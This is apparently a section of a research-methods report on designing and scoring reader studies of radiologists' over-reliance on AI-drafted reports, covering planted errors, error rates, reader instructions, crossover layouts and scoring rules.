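A drafting model's own errors have the content and wording that readers will meet in practice, but researchers cannot choose them. A model may miss dozens of faint nodules and almost never confuse left and right, which leaves too few left-right errors to study. Its errors may also cluster in difficult cases. If readers accept more omissions than left-right errors, the reason could be the kind of error or that the omissions were in harder images.

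Planting errors removes this confusion, because the same case can have a correct version and a wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 invented breast cases in text form. One version of each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk that agreed with the experts' opinion, and the other included an estimate that did not. Each of the 20 residents saw only one version of any case.

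The drawback is that a planted error may be too obvious. The wrong risks in that study differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. The residents' median confidence in the AI was 4 out of 5 for the right risks and 2 for the wrong ones, so they had evidently noticed many of the errors. If a real tool's errors were harder to notice, the study would understate how often people accept them.

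One compromise is to make smaller changes to real output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category and left the rest unchanged. The unchanged outputs may still contain the system's own errors, so researchers have to check them too.

For complete drafts, the closest example is a pilot study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024). It used 20 chest CT scans in two groups of ten, matched for age, sex and complexity. GPT-4 drafted a report for each scan by adding the original report's findings to a standard template for a normal scan, then introduced one to three errors in half the drafts. Three readers edited either these drafts or the plain template. Median reporting time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 with the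 drafts. The final reports averaged 0.38 clinically significant errors with the template and 0.27 with the drafts, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is encouraging, but at most about half of the 30 reports written from drafts can have started from a faulty one, too few to show whether readers were catching the planted errors. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not, which may help a reader catch an invented finding but cannot mark an omitted one. Acosta and colleagues warn that simulated drafts may not resemble a real model's, and recommend using real ones in the next trial.

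### Writing and checking the errors

Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, published the full instructions they gave GPT-4.1 for inserting errors. The model adds false findings to a correct report or removes true ones, with one, two or three errors per report. The main rules are:

- put no more than one error in a sentence;
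- change the meaning and not just the wording, so that replacing "normal" with "unremarkable" does not count;
- make each error important enough to affect diagnosis or treatment;
- add only findings that fit the body region and the type of scan;
- after an omission, leave a report that still reads naturally.

The researchers then use a second request to GPT-4.1 to check whether each change is plausible. This check rejects changes such as a thyroid finding on a pelvic scan, or a finding that conflicts unrealistically with the rest of the report. If a change fails, the model gets up to five more attempts, and the researchers drop any report that still fails. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports found six implausible.

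*ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, did less well on this test. A clinician judged 17 of 100 altered chest X-ray reports implausible. Its list of 12 error types is broader, though, and includes wrong severity, wrong measurements and misplaced tubes. Three radiologists helped write the list, partly from mistakes they had marked in a real model's reports. The software changes a tube's position only if the report mentions a tube.

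Both teams created material to test or train software that checks reports, which is different from testing a radiologist who has the image open. A clue left in the text can give the error away. In one ReXErr example, a breathing tube ends 4.3 mm above the point where the windpipe divides according to the findings, but 4.3 cm above it according to the impression. A reader could catch that without looking at the X-ray. Bologna and colleagues' examples contain subtler clues. In one report, the model removes a hip fracture but leaves in the mild swelling around it.

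The following invented chest X-ray report avoids such clues by changing the findings and the impression together.

| Version | Findings | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Small left pleural effusion. 12 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. The lungs are otherwise clear. No pneumothorax. | Small left pleural effusion. Right upper lobe nodule; CT advised. |
| Invented finding | Small left pleural effusion. 12 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. The lungs are otherwise clear. Small right pneumothorax. | Small left pleural effusion. Small right pneumothorax. Right upper lobe nodule; CT advised. |
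| Omitted finding | Small left pleural effusion. The lungs are clear. No pneumothorax. | Small left pleural effusion. |
| Wrong side | Small right pleural effusion. 12 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. The lungs are otherwise clear. No pneumothorax. | Small right pleural effusion. Right upper lobe nodule; CT advised. |

Each altered version contains one error, even though the error affects more than one sentence. When researchers omit the nodule, they also have to delete the word "otherwise", because it would suggest that something was missing. The draft then falsely states that the lungs are clear. Researchers could delete that sentence too, but readers might react differently to a draft that doesn't mention the lungs than to one that calls them clear. Researchers should therefore choose one form or study both separately.

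Making several versions of one report also lets researchers compare kinds of error without changing the case. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (2026) used this design to test language models, with four copies of each of 256 reports and a different kind of error in each copy. One kind, a physiologically impossible finding, would be a poor choice for a reader study because readers could detect it from the text alone.

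People should check the finished drafts even if software has already done so. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (2025), a resident inserted errors and board-certified radiologists decided together which to keep, leaving 397 errors in 100 reports. About four errors per report is fine for testing software, but a reader who finds the first two will probably start to distrust the rest of the draft.

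For a reader study, the checkers also need the images. They should confirm that each planted error is wrong, that an attentive radiologist could see that it is wrong, and that the rest of the draft is right. They should also grade how serious each error is, since reviewers often judge planted errors to be minor. Asking another radiologist to look for the errors without the images is an easy way to find clues left in the text.

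### How many drafts should be wrong

If a tool makes an error in 5% of its drafts, a reader must read 800 drafts to see 40 errors. At the median of 435 seconds per report in the study by Acosta and colleagues, that would take about 97 hours. If 20% of drafts had errors, it would take about 24 hours. Experiments therefore use high error rates. For example, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases in a mammography set that Hall (2026) describes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

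Planting so many errors may make readers warier than they would be in practice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how error rates affected reliance among 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

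More errors did reduce reliance, but five times as many cut the bids by only about a fifth. The effect on radiologists could be smaller, because the experiment showed people every failure and then gave them the total, whereas radiologists know only about the errors they notice. A radiologist who accepts most of the errors may finish the study thinking that the tool is excellent. The effect could also be larger, because a radiologist who notices a missed cancer may take it more seriously than a badly drawn diagram.

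Some studies begin with correct output to build confidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) gave radiologists ten correct suggestions before a set of 40 with 12 wrong ones, and Sánchez describes the first ten as a way to establish the system's credibility. This imitates practice reasonably well, because a radiologist who has used a good tool for months would have seen long runs of correct drafts. But a sudden jump from no errors to 30% is unlike practice, and it could surprise readers at first and make them suspicious later. Spreading a smaller share of errors through a longer set avoids the jump but needs more reading time. With enough readers, researchers could give different groups different error rates and measure the effect directly.

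### What readers are told

In some experiments the AI is a sham: a researcher writes the output and presents it as a program's. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists whether patients needed a follow-up CT after a chest X-ray. The correct answers for all 90 patients were already known from CT scans, and from biopsies for the cancers. A researcher chose every "AI" result and made 12 of them wrong.

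The radiologists believed they were evaluating several AI programs. They were told that each program had an area under the curve above 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the sham results did meet that threshold. They knew that the set contained more disease than usual, but not that half the patients had lung cancer.

For the four cancers that the sham AI labeled normal, the radiologists failed to recommend a CT in 2.7% of readings without AI and in 20.7% to 33.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the AI result. For the eight healthy patients it labeled abnormal, they recommended an unneeded CT in 51.4% of readings without AI and in 80.5% to 86.0% with it. The analysis included five readers, so the cancer comparison had only 20 readings per condition. The size of that effect is therefore uncertain, but the radiologists missed more cancers with AI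 than without it in every condition.

The instructions given to readers can change how much they over-rely on AI. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told people about the faults of a tool that marks possible cancers on mammograms. A mild message had no effect, but a stronger warning reduced over-reliance, including in an experiment where cancers were rarer. A study that firmly warns its readers about AI errors therefore measures over-reliance under a warning. If a hospital will give its radiologists only an accuracy figure and a short demonstration, the study should do the same. Researchers should also publish the exact wording of their instructions.

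Researchers should not tell readers which drafts are wrong or how many, but everything they do say about accuracy can be true. Bernstein and colleagues chose sham results that matched the figure they gave readers. Staying truthful is harder when the error rate is high. If researchers quote a tool's real accuracy of 95% and then plant errors in a third of its drafts, they are misleading readers about the drafts in front of them, and an ethics committee has to approve the deception.

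At the end of the study, researchers should ask each reader what they had suspected, preferably before explaining the deception, because readers who have just heard about the planted errors may find it hard to say what they had believed earlier. Bernstein and colleagues did both, and excluded one of their six radiologists from the analysis because that reader had doubted the story and guessed that the experimenter might be interested in the radiologists' own behaviour.

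## Deciding who reads what, and in which order

Researchers have to decide who reads which cases, in what order, and which cases come with a draft. The usual design is a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, in which several readers interpret several cases. Radiologists differ in skill, scans differ in difficulty, and a scan that one radiologist finds easy may be hard for another. With only one reader, researchers could not separate the effect of the drafts from that reader's habits. Using several readers and cases also lets them estimate how well a result would hold for other readers and cases.

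### Four ways to share out the cases

The table shows four layouts for an invented study with ten readers and 40 cases. The times are based on the medians from the chest CT pilot by Acosta and colleagues, which were 435 seconds per report with a draft and 573 without.

| Layout | Who reads what | Total readings | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | All ten readers read all 40 cases twice, with and without the draft | 800 | 112 hours |
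| Crossover, each case once per reader | Everyone reads all 40 cases once; five readers get drafts for cases 1–20, the other five for cases 21–40 | 400 | 56 hours |
| Split-plot | Five readers read cases 1–20 twice, with and without the draft; the other five do the same with cases 21–40 | 400 | 56 hours |
| Separate groups | Five readers read all 40 cases with drafts; the other five read all 40 without | 400 | 56 hours |

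A fully crossed study allows the closest comparison. Every reader reads every case both ways, so neither a better reader nor an easier case can explain a difference. But it takes each reader about 11 hours, and readers may remember a case when they see it again.

The crossover with one reading per case avoids the memory problem. Researchers can still compare each reader's work with and without drafts, although on different cases, and each case with and without its draft, although by different readers. That is enough to estimate excess error acceptance. It cannot reveal individual harmful reversals, because no reader answers the same case twice. (Fully crossed and split-plot studies can be crossovers too, if half the readings with drafts come first and half come second.)

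A split-plot study divides a fully crossed study into blocks. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, an FDA presentation, explains that this can be efficient because readings of the same case are correlated, so a tenth reader of one scan adds less information than a first reader of a new scan. His main example is VIPER, a study of digital and film mammography in which 20 readers worked in four groups. With 3,080 readings, it estimated specificity with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty due to chance) of 0.040. According to his model, a fully crossed study with the same number of healthy women would have needed 6,160 readings to reach 0.039.

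Researchers need more cases to get this advantage from a fixed number of readings. In a study of over-reliance, each extra case needs a reference standard and a planted error, so a split-plot layout moves some of the work from the readers to the researchers.

Separate groups are simple to run, and no reader has to switch between ways of working. However, the readers who get drafts may happen to be better than those who don't. Gallas warns that studies need more readers, cases and readings when different people read in each condition. The prospective study *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* used separate groups with real patients. One group of junior radiologists edited AI drafts, and the other reported without them. A senior radiologist revised and finalised the reports before anyone used them in care, which made the test safer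 for patients. Some of the gap in report quality could still reflect differences between the two groups of juniors.

The risk is greater when the drafts aren't randomly assigned. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compared radiologists' work using AI drafts with their own earlier work and with that of colleagues in the same section who had not used the drafts. Physics World reports that the study covered 23,960 radiographs and that average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The comparison with colleagues helps to rule out a general speeding-up across the hospital. But radiologists who take up a new tool may differ from those who don't, and they may use it more on images that suit it.

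Planted errors complicate all these layouts, because the study then needs three conditions: no draft, a correct draft and a wrong draft. One solution is to rotate the conditions. In this invented example, 12 readers read 60 cases:

| | Cases 1–20 | Cases 21–40 | Cases 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers 1–4 | No draft | Correct draft | Wrong draft |
| Readers 5–8 | Wrong draft | No draft | Correct draft |
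| Readers 9–12 | Correct draft | Wrong draft | No draft |

Each reader sees a case only once, and each case appears in all three conditions. The study yields 240 readings with wrong drafts and 240 readings of the same cases without drafts, and takes each reader about eight hours. It also meets Gallas's rules of thumb of at least three readers per case and 20 cases of each class per reader. His classes are patients with and without the disease, but correct and wrong drafts are a reasonable parallel.

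Half the drafts in this example are wrong, which could make readers suspicious. Giving each reader another 60 cases with correct drafts would reduce the share of wrong drafts to 20%, but would take each reader about seven more hours.

Researchers should also randomize the order of cases separately for each reader. In a later study by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues, readers approved a growing share of drafts without edits as time went on, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. If most planted errors came late in such a study, readers would see them when they were most inclined to accept a draft.

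### When the reader sees the draft

Drafting tools are meant for a workflow in which the draft is there when the radiologist opens the case. An experiment that copies this workflow allows anchoring and narrowed search to have their full effect on the reader, but researchers then have to estimate the unaided error rate from other readings.

Researchers can instead withhold the draft until the reader has finished an unaided report, as Myronenko and colleagues did with CT scans. The unaided report supplies the first answers that RAIR and RSR require. The two readings can be minutes apart, so the study doesn't need a washout, an interval meant to let readers forget the case.

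But committing to an answer before seeing the draft may itself reduce over-reliance, as it may in other two-step experiments. A reader who has already described a nodule has a reason to question a draft that omits it. If so, the measured rate of harmful reversals would apply to hospitals that hide the draft until the radiologist has dictated a report, but not to those that show it immediately.

Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning half the readers to write their own report before seeing the AI draft and half to start from the draft, with the same errors planted in both groups' drafts. The difference in how often the groups accept those errors would show how much committing to an answer first protects readers. Researchers would also need some readers to review the case again without a draft, because people catch some of their own mistakes on a second look, and those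 corrections would otherwise be credited to the AI.

Using separate sessions provides an independent answer while keeping the workflow realistic. The reader reports a case without a draft in one session and with the draft in the other, after a washout period. Mallett and colleagues say that studies often leave at least a month between readings of the same case, and the CT colonography study they analysed left two months. In VIPER, the minimum was 27 days and the median was 50.

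Memory tends to make a reader's second report on a case resemble the first. A radiologist who found a nodule when working alone may remember it and notice that the draft leaves it out. One who accepted a false pneumothorax from a draft may report it again when working alone. Either way, the draft's influence appears smaller than it was, so balancing the order of the sessions does not remove the problem. A longer washout between sessions helps, and so does leaving out cases with memorable features, such as a rare device or a swallowed object.

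Readers sometimes contradict themselves even when they don't remember a case. If a radiologist reports a nodule in March but not in May, the draft shown in May might not be the reason. Researchers can have readers interpret some cases twice without a draft, then compare how often their answers change with how often they change when the second reading includes a wrong draft.

A few tools don't fit any of these arrangements. Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, tested one that suggests a few findings and then proposes the next words as the radiologist types, like autocomplete. Three radiologists reported 50 chest X-rays twice, once with AI and once without, and either reading was equally likely to come first. Average writing time was 114 seconds without AI and 105 seconds with it, a difference that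 could be due to chance. The readings took place over several days but had no formal washout period between them, so memory of the first reading may have reduced the difference.

The tool bases each suggestion on the report text so far as well as the image, so two radiologists may see different suggestions for the same X-ray. Researchers therefore cannot plant an error in advance and expect every reader to see it. They would have to record every suggestion, judge which were wrong and count how many of the wrong ones each reader accepted. In that study, the three radiologists accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of suggestions, but these rates include correct suggestions.

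### A blank page, a template or a colleague's draft

The readings without an AI draft also need a starting point, such as a blank page or a template, and the choice affects the result. Pellegrini and colleagues had their radiologists type on a blank page without templates, which comes closest to measuring what they would have found and written alone. But many radiologists never work this way, so comparing against a blank page can exaggerate the time a drafting tool would save them.

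Acosta and colleagues used a normal template, as is standard in many departments. It already contains lines such as "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax", and the radiologist changes those that don't fit. A normal template therefore resembles an AI draft that omits every abnormality. With either one, if the radiologist misses a nodule, the false statement that there is none stays in the report.

Comparing the AI draft with a template can hide over-reliance on drafts that omit findings. In the earlier example of a faint nodule, 50% of readers sign the draft that omits it and 40% miss it when they start from a blank page, an excess of 10 percentage points. If 47% miss it when they start from a template, the excess is only 3 points, even though readers handled the AI draft the same way. The problem doesn't arise with invented findings, because a normal template contains none.

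A hospital that already uses templates would want to know whether AI drafts are worse than those templates, which is what the 3 points measure. The 10 points are closer to over-reliance as this report defines it. A study with enough readers could include both a blank page and a template. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes a 2026 study in *Radiology* that looked at structured reporting with and without AI, which helps to separate the effect of a fixed format from that of the AI. The researchers also recommended testing how the timing of AI output and interface design affect readers.

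Drafts by a human colleague can be used to study another question, whether radiologists accept more errors from an AI system than from, say, a trainee. Real drafts from the two sources are a poor test because their quality differs. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), for example, both senior and resident radiologists gave original human reports higher scores than AI-generated ones. If readers corrected more in the AI drafts, there might simply have been more to correct.

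To measure the effect of labeling a report as AI-written, researchers can give all readers the same text, with the same planted errors, and tell some that a trainee wrote it and others that an AI system did. Any difference in acceptance would then come from the label. To study the effect of fluent writing, they could keep the label the same and give some readers a version in a trainee's rougher wording.

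### A chest CT pilot

The three readers in the December 2024 pilot by Acosta and colleagues were a board-certified radiologist and two residents. Each reported all 20 scans once, using drafts for one set of ten and templates for the other. The researchers lost one report to a recording error, which left 30 reports written from drafts and 29 from templates.

The design suits the question well because no reader saw a scan twice, so memory could not affect the results, and the researchers had matched the two sets of scans. But with three readers, two must have had drafts for one set and the third for the other, so any remaining difference between the sets could bias the comparison.

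The readers' mean times show how unevenly the drafts saved time:

| Reader | Mean time with template | Mean time with draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 717 seconds | 398 seconds |
| Reader 2 | 361 seconds | 322 seconds |
| Reader 3 | 947 seconds | 1,015 seconds |

Most of the time saved came from one reader. Another, Reader 3, was slower on average with drafts, although their median time fell slightly, from 904 to 879 seconds. With ten scans in each condition, a few difficult ones could explain why the mean rose while the median fell.

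An experienced radiologist who was not one of the readers checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors. The averages correspond to 8 errors in the 30 reports written from drafts and 11 in the 29 written from templates. Acosta and colleagues conclude in their abstract that drafts can speed up reporting "while maintaining diagnostic accuracy". The data are compatible with that, but three fewer errors is weak evidence that accuracy stayed the same, and weaker evidence that the readers caught the planted errors.

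About 15 of the 30 reports started from a faulty draft. If those drafts had two errors each on average, readers met about 30 planted errors. Acosta and colleagues don't report how many of the 8 significant errors in the signed reports were planted, so readers may have accepted between 0 and 8 significant planted errors, or up to about 27% of those planted. They may also have left in others that the checker considered minor.

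Even a perfect result would have been weak evidence with only 15 faulty drafts. If the readers had removed every planted error, the true share of faulty drafts signed with an error left in could still plausibly be as high as 18%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If 3 of the 15 signed reports had kept an error, the 95% interval would run from about 4% to 48%. Both calculations treat the 15 reports as independent, but they came from three people and a small number of scans, so the real uncertainty is larger. To bring the upper limit below 5%, readers would have to remove every planted error from about 60 faulty drafts.

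Each reader had only about five faulty drafts, compared with the 20 that Gallas's rule would suggest, so the pilot cannot show whether one reader was careful and another was not. The researchers compared reports from faulty drafts and from correct drafts with those from templates and found no significant difference, but they acknowledge that these groups were small and that larger studies need to confirm the result.

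The highlighting of abnormal findings may have saved time as well as exposing invented findings. Reports shown as plain text might therefore take longer to check, and readers might accept more errors in them.

Four of the seven authors, including Acosta, worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of the four, Pranav Rajpurkar, co-founded it. The company develops AI that drafts CT reports, so it has an interest in showing that drafts are fast and safe. The results could still be right, but this is a reason for an independent team to repeat the study with more readers and more planted errors.

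### When the AI always comes second

In the much larger AIRead study by Hong and colleagues, published in *Radiology*, the five radiologists read all 758 chest X-rays without drafts in the first session and with them in the second. AuntMinnie reports that average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. In a subset of 258 X-rays, sensitivity rose from 77.7% to 87.4% for pleural lesions and from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest).

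The radiologists always used the AI drafts in the second session, when they had already seen every X-ray and practised the reporting task hundreds of times. Either could make them faster, and a second look could help them find more. Because of this order confound, we can't tell how much the drafts contributed and how much came from it being the second session.

Reversing the order for half the readers would have separated them. Suppose that practice saves the same amount of time whichever condition comes first. Then:

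time saved with drafts when drafts come second = effect of drafts + effect of practice

time saved with drafts when drafts come first = effect of drafts − effect of practice

When one group of readers gets drafts first and another gets them second, the average of the two groups' time savings is the effect of the drafts. For example, suppose drafts save 9.4 seconds and practice saves 5. Readers who get drafts second will appear to save 14.4 seconds, the figure that Hong and colleagues found, and readers who get drafts first will appear to save only 4.4, so the average is 9.4. If drafts instead save 14.4 seconds and practice has no effect, both groups will save 14.4. A study with only one order cannot distinguish these possibilities.

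The reading order may also have made the drafts look safer. The radiologists had examined every X-ray without help before they saw a draft, and any memory of what they found could have helped them notice the draft's errors. Radiologists in ordinary practice would not have that advantage.

Some of the evidence is harder to explain by reading order. Practice might change what a radiologist sees, but it would hardly lead four of the five to use the draft's phrase about calcified granulomas, so the draft clearly influenced their wording.

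Agreement scores between the readers' reports also rose slightly in the second session. This does not necessarily mean the reports were more accurate, because people who edit the same text tend to agree even where it is wrong. Some of the researchers worked for Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, or for Kakaocorp.

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Eight radiologists at a hospital in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then reported them again with it after a four-week washout. Median reporting time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. The washout may have reduced memory of individual cases, but the AI-assisted reading always came second.

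The AI session also used a worklist that put urgent cases first, and the radiologists had spent a month getting used to the software. They reported the X-rays during live work in the first session but reread them from saved images in the second, when they may have felt less pressure to be thorough. The first session was timed using the hospital's image archive and the second using the AI platform. Sridharan and colleagues recommend that future studies test the worklist and the reporting tool separately. They did not assess diagnostic accuracy, so the time saved could include time that radiologists should have spent checking.

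A study with a fixed order can still make one fair comparison if it randomises something within the second session. Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital did this in a study published in August 2026, which RT Medical describes. Ten readers interpreted images from 100 patients without help, then again with one of two randomly assigned models, which were right in 76% and 27% of cases. Practice could account for part of the change between sessions, but it should affect readers similarly whichever model they get, so the difference between the models is better evidence of the AI's effect.

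### Alternating blocks in abdominal CT

In *First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT*, a 2025 conference abstract by Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues, seven radiologists each interpreted 50 scans, switching every five cases between AI drafts and standard reporting. Each reader started with a randomly chosen condition, so practice and tiredness affected both conditions about equally. Each reader saw each scan only once, so memory of an earlier reading could not affect the results.

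When an acute abnormality was present according to the reference, readers agreed with the reference 86% of the time with drafts and 63% without. When an abnormality was absent, they agreed 98% of the time with drafts and 97% without. Readers also felt more confident and reported less mental effort with drafts. However, overall agreement across the 16 acute conditions did not differ significantly.

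The gain from 63% to 86% is less impressive than it would be with an independent reference. The researchers judged each reader against a consensus of the other readers' reports, and many of those readers had worked from the same AI draft. Suppose an AI draft wrongly includes appendicitis, five of seven readers receive it and accept the error, and the two without a draft correctly report a normal appendix. If the majority decides the consensus, the five who accepted the error are scored as right and the other two as having missed a disease.

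An error that many readers accept can therefore raise the score for AI drafts and lower the score for unaided reading. The abstract doesn't indicate how often this happened, and the drafts may well have helped readers find real disease. An outside reference, such as surgical findings or a panel that had not seen the drafts, would distinguish accepted errors from real disease.

Every scan also had at least one acute abnormality. Readers who noticed this would have had reason to keep searching when a draft seemed normal, so the study probably made omissions easier to catch than in a hospital. The work came from a2z Radiology AI, and several of the chest CT pilot's authors took part, so the two studies are not independent.

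### More than 20,000 cases

Aidoc announced a far larger comparison on 30 November 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialist radiologists reviewed reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which ones had started from First Read drafts. They found discrepancies that were likely to be clinically important in these shares of reports:

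| Type of scan | With First Read | Without First Read | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 2.4% | 4.4% | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% | 31% |

The reviewers did not know which reports used AI, so their opinion of the technology could not easily affect their ratings. The large number of cases also makes chance a less likely explanation than in the small studies. But the announcement, which calls the study preliminary, does not explain why some cases were read with First Read and others without it. If more careful radiologists chose to use it, or if it was used on simpler scans, those reports would contain fewer discrepancies even if the drafts had no effect, and a larger number of cases would not correct for this.

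Random assignment would make the benefit more convincing, but average discrepancy rates would still not measure over-reliance. Comparing each disputed report with its original draft would at least show how many discrepancies were already in the draft.

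## Scoring the signed report

Error totals like those from the chest CT pilot by Acosta and colleagues don't show what happened to each planted error. To track them, researchers need a list with one entry per error, giving the wrong statement, the correct one and every place in the draft where the error appears. They then check each entry against every signed report on the same case.

### Four outcomes for a draft error

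Suppose a draft contains the line "Fracture of the left sixth rib", but the X-ray shows the fracture on the right. The reader's edits can lead to four outcomes:

| Outcome | Line in the signed report |
|---|---|
| Kept | "Left sixth rib fracture." |
| Softened | "Possible fracture of the left sixth rib." |
| Corrected | "Fracture of the right sixth rib." |
| Replaced by another error | "No rib fracture." |

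An error counts as kept even if the reader rewords it, as in the first row. In the last row, the reader has noticed that the left rib is intact but has not found the fracture on the right. Deleting the line would also leave that fracture out of the report. But if the draft had invented a fracture, deleting the line would correct the report. These cases look the same in a log of which sentences the reader changed, so an assessor has to compare the final wording with the reference standard.

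If a reader corrects an error in the findings but leaves it in the impression, it should count as kept, since a referring doctor may read only the impression. Errors that readers add themselves should be listed separately, because they affect the total number of errors but not the share of draft errors accepted. Replaced errors are also left out of the error acceptance rate, since the original mistake is gone. Studies should still report how many there were, because counting them as corrections would overstate how well readers check drafts.

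Researchers need to decide how to count softened errors before scoring begins. The simplest rule is to count them as still present in the main analysis, because the signed report still contains the false claim and a doctor may act on it. For example, "possible fracture of the left sixth rib" still directs attention to the wrong side of the chest. A second analysis can count every softened error as corrected, to show how much the choice of rule changes the result. In the invented study with 400 planted errors, 140 remained in the signed reports. If 30 of those were softened, the error acceptance rate is 35% under the first rule and 27.5% under the second.

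The same rule for counting softened errors has to apply to the readings without a draft. If readers softened 10 of the 40 matching errors in those readings, the excess is 25 percentage points when softened errors count and 20 when they don't. Giving each softened error half a point would produce a single figure, but that weight has no clinical basis.

### Splitting, matching and blinding

Two radiologists rarely describe a scan in the same sentences, so assessors first split each report into findings. A finding is a single observation, such as "small left pleural effusion" or "no pneumothorax". They then match the findings to the reference standard. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, set out rules for both steps. They wrote them for software that compares two reports, but people can use them as well:

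- match findings that concern the same organ and abnormality, even if the reports disagree about whether it is present;
- treat a wrong side as an error within a match, so that it counts once and not as an invented finding plus an omitted one;
- let one finding match several, so that "bilateral effusions" can match a right effusion and a left one;
- keep normal statements that answer the clinical question, such as "no pulmonary embolism" on a scan that a doctor ordered to look for one.

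Assessors should not know whether a report began as an AI draft, a template or a blank page. Hiding the label may not be enough, because assessors could recognize the drafting model's typical phrasing. When Li and colleagues asked radiologists to rate reports on liver MRI, they varied the wording of the AI's sentences so that stock phrases would not reveal their source. Researchers can't reword signed reports so freely, because doing so could remove a hedge. They can instead have an assistant copy the findings into a plain list, keeping every "possible" and "probably".

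The assessors also need a list of the planted errors that doesn't reveal which condition each report came from. For each case, they can answer the same question about every report, such as "Does this report place a rib fracture on the left?", regardless of whether the reader had a wrong draft, a correct draft or no draft. Without such questions, they may overlook errors. Four radiologists who searched altered CT reports for Corbière and colleagues, without knowing what was planted, logged on average 70% to 84% as many errors as the reports were meant to contain. If the reader and the assessor both overlooked an error, it would look as if the reader had caught it. The assessors should therefore answer the questions about planted errors and also read the whole report for other errors.

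To score errors about change over time, assessors need the earlier scan as well as the current one. *RADAR* (2026), a set of corrections to preliminary CT reports, leaves out every correction of this kind because a single scan cannot confirm it.

Two assessors should score each report independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The study should publish how often the first two agreed before the third was consulted, separately for each outcome, because high overall agreement can hide disagreement about details. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, three radiologists agreed moderately when they scored whole reports on a three-level scale. But they often disagreed about which sentences needed correcting, with a consensus of 14.57% for the original reports and only slightly higher for the AI ones.

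### RADPEER and other whole-report scores

Many radiology departments already score reports through RADPEER, the peer-review programme of the American College of Radiology (ACR). A radiologist who looks at a patient's older images while interpreting a new scan also scores the earlier interpretation, as ACR's *RADPEER* page explains. The college plans to replace the programme with a version called RADPEER QI, which adds case conferences and other shared learning. ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* defines the current scores:

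| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the interpretation |
| 2a | An understandable miss, unlikely to be significant |
| 2b | An understandable miss, likely to be significant |
| 3a | Radiologists should get this right most of the time; unlikely to be clinically significant |
| 3b | Radiologists should get this right most of the time; likely to be clinically significant |

One score for a whole interpretation can miss an error that the reader left in. If a draft correctly describes pneumonia and six other findings but puts a rib fracture on the wrong side, and the reader leaves the error in, a reviewer focused on the pneumonia may still give the signed report a 1. If another draft contains two serious errors and the reader fixes one, the report can still get a 3b, the same score as if the reader had fixed neither. The difference between a 2 and a 3 depends on how hard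 the finding is for radiologists in general, so it doesn't show whether this reader would have got it right without the draft.

Reviewers also disagree about the scores. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, a 2012 study, 21 specialist radiologists used an older version of RADPEER to score 25 cases, each with a description of the discrepancy. Their agreement was close to chance (kappa 0.11) and rose only to 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scores to two groups. In 20 of the cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy. A study might still collect RADPEER scores so a hospital can compare them with its own records, but the scores can't replace the list of errors.

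### Severity and the RadMatch benchmark

Corbière and colleagues, most of whom work at the French company Raidium, released a benchmark with RadMatch in September 2026. It shows how far researchers can misjudge the importance of the errors they plant. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote three altered versions of each of 100 reports on chest and abdominal CT scans. Each version had up to seven errors, and the plan required every error to be clinically significant. Four board-certified radiologists who did not know the plan compared the versions with the original reports, with two radiologists reading each version.

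The radiologists logged 1,582 errors. Of these, 57% were hallucinations (invented findings), 14% were errors of certainty and 9% were omissions. They judged 71% of the hallucinations insignificant and only 29% of all errors significant. Corbière and colleagues explain that an added finding is often benign. The radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of versions with nothing planted, which suggests they weren't inflating the count with trivial objections.

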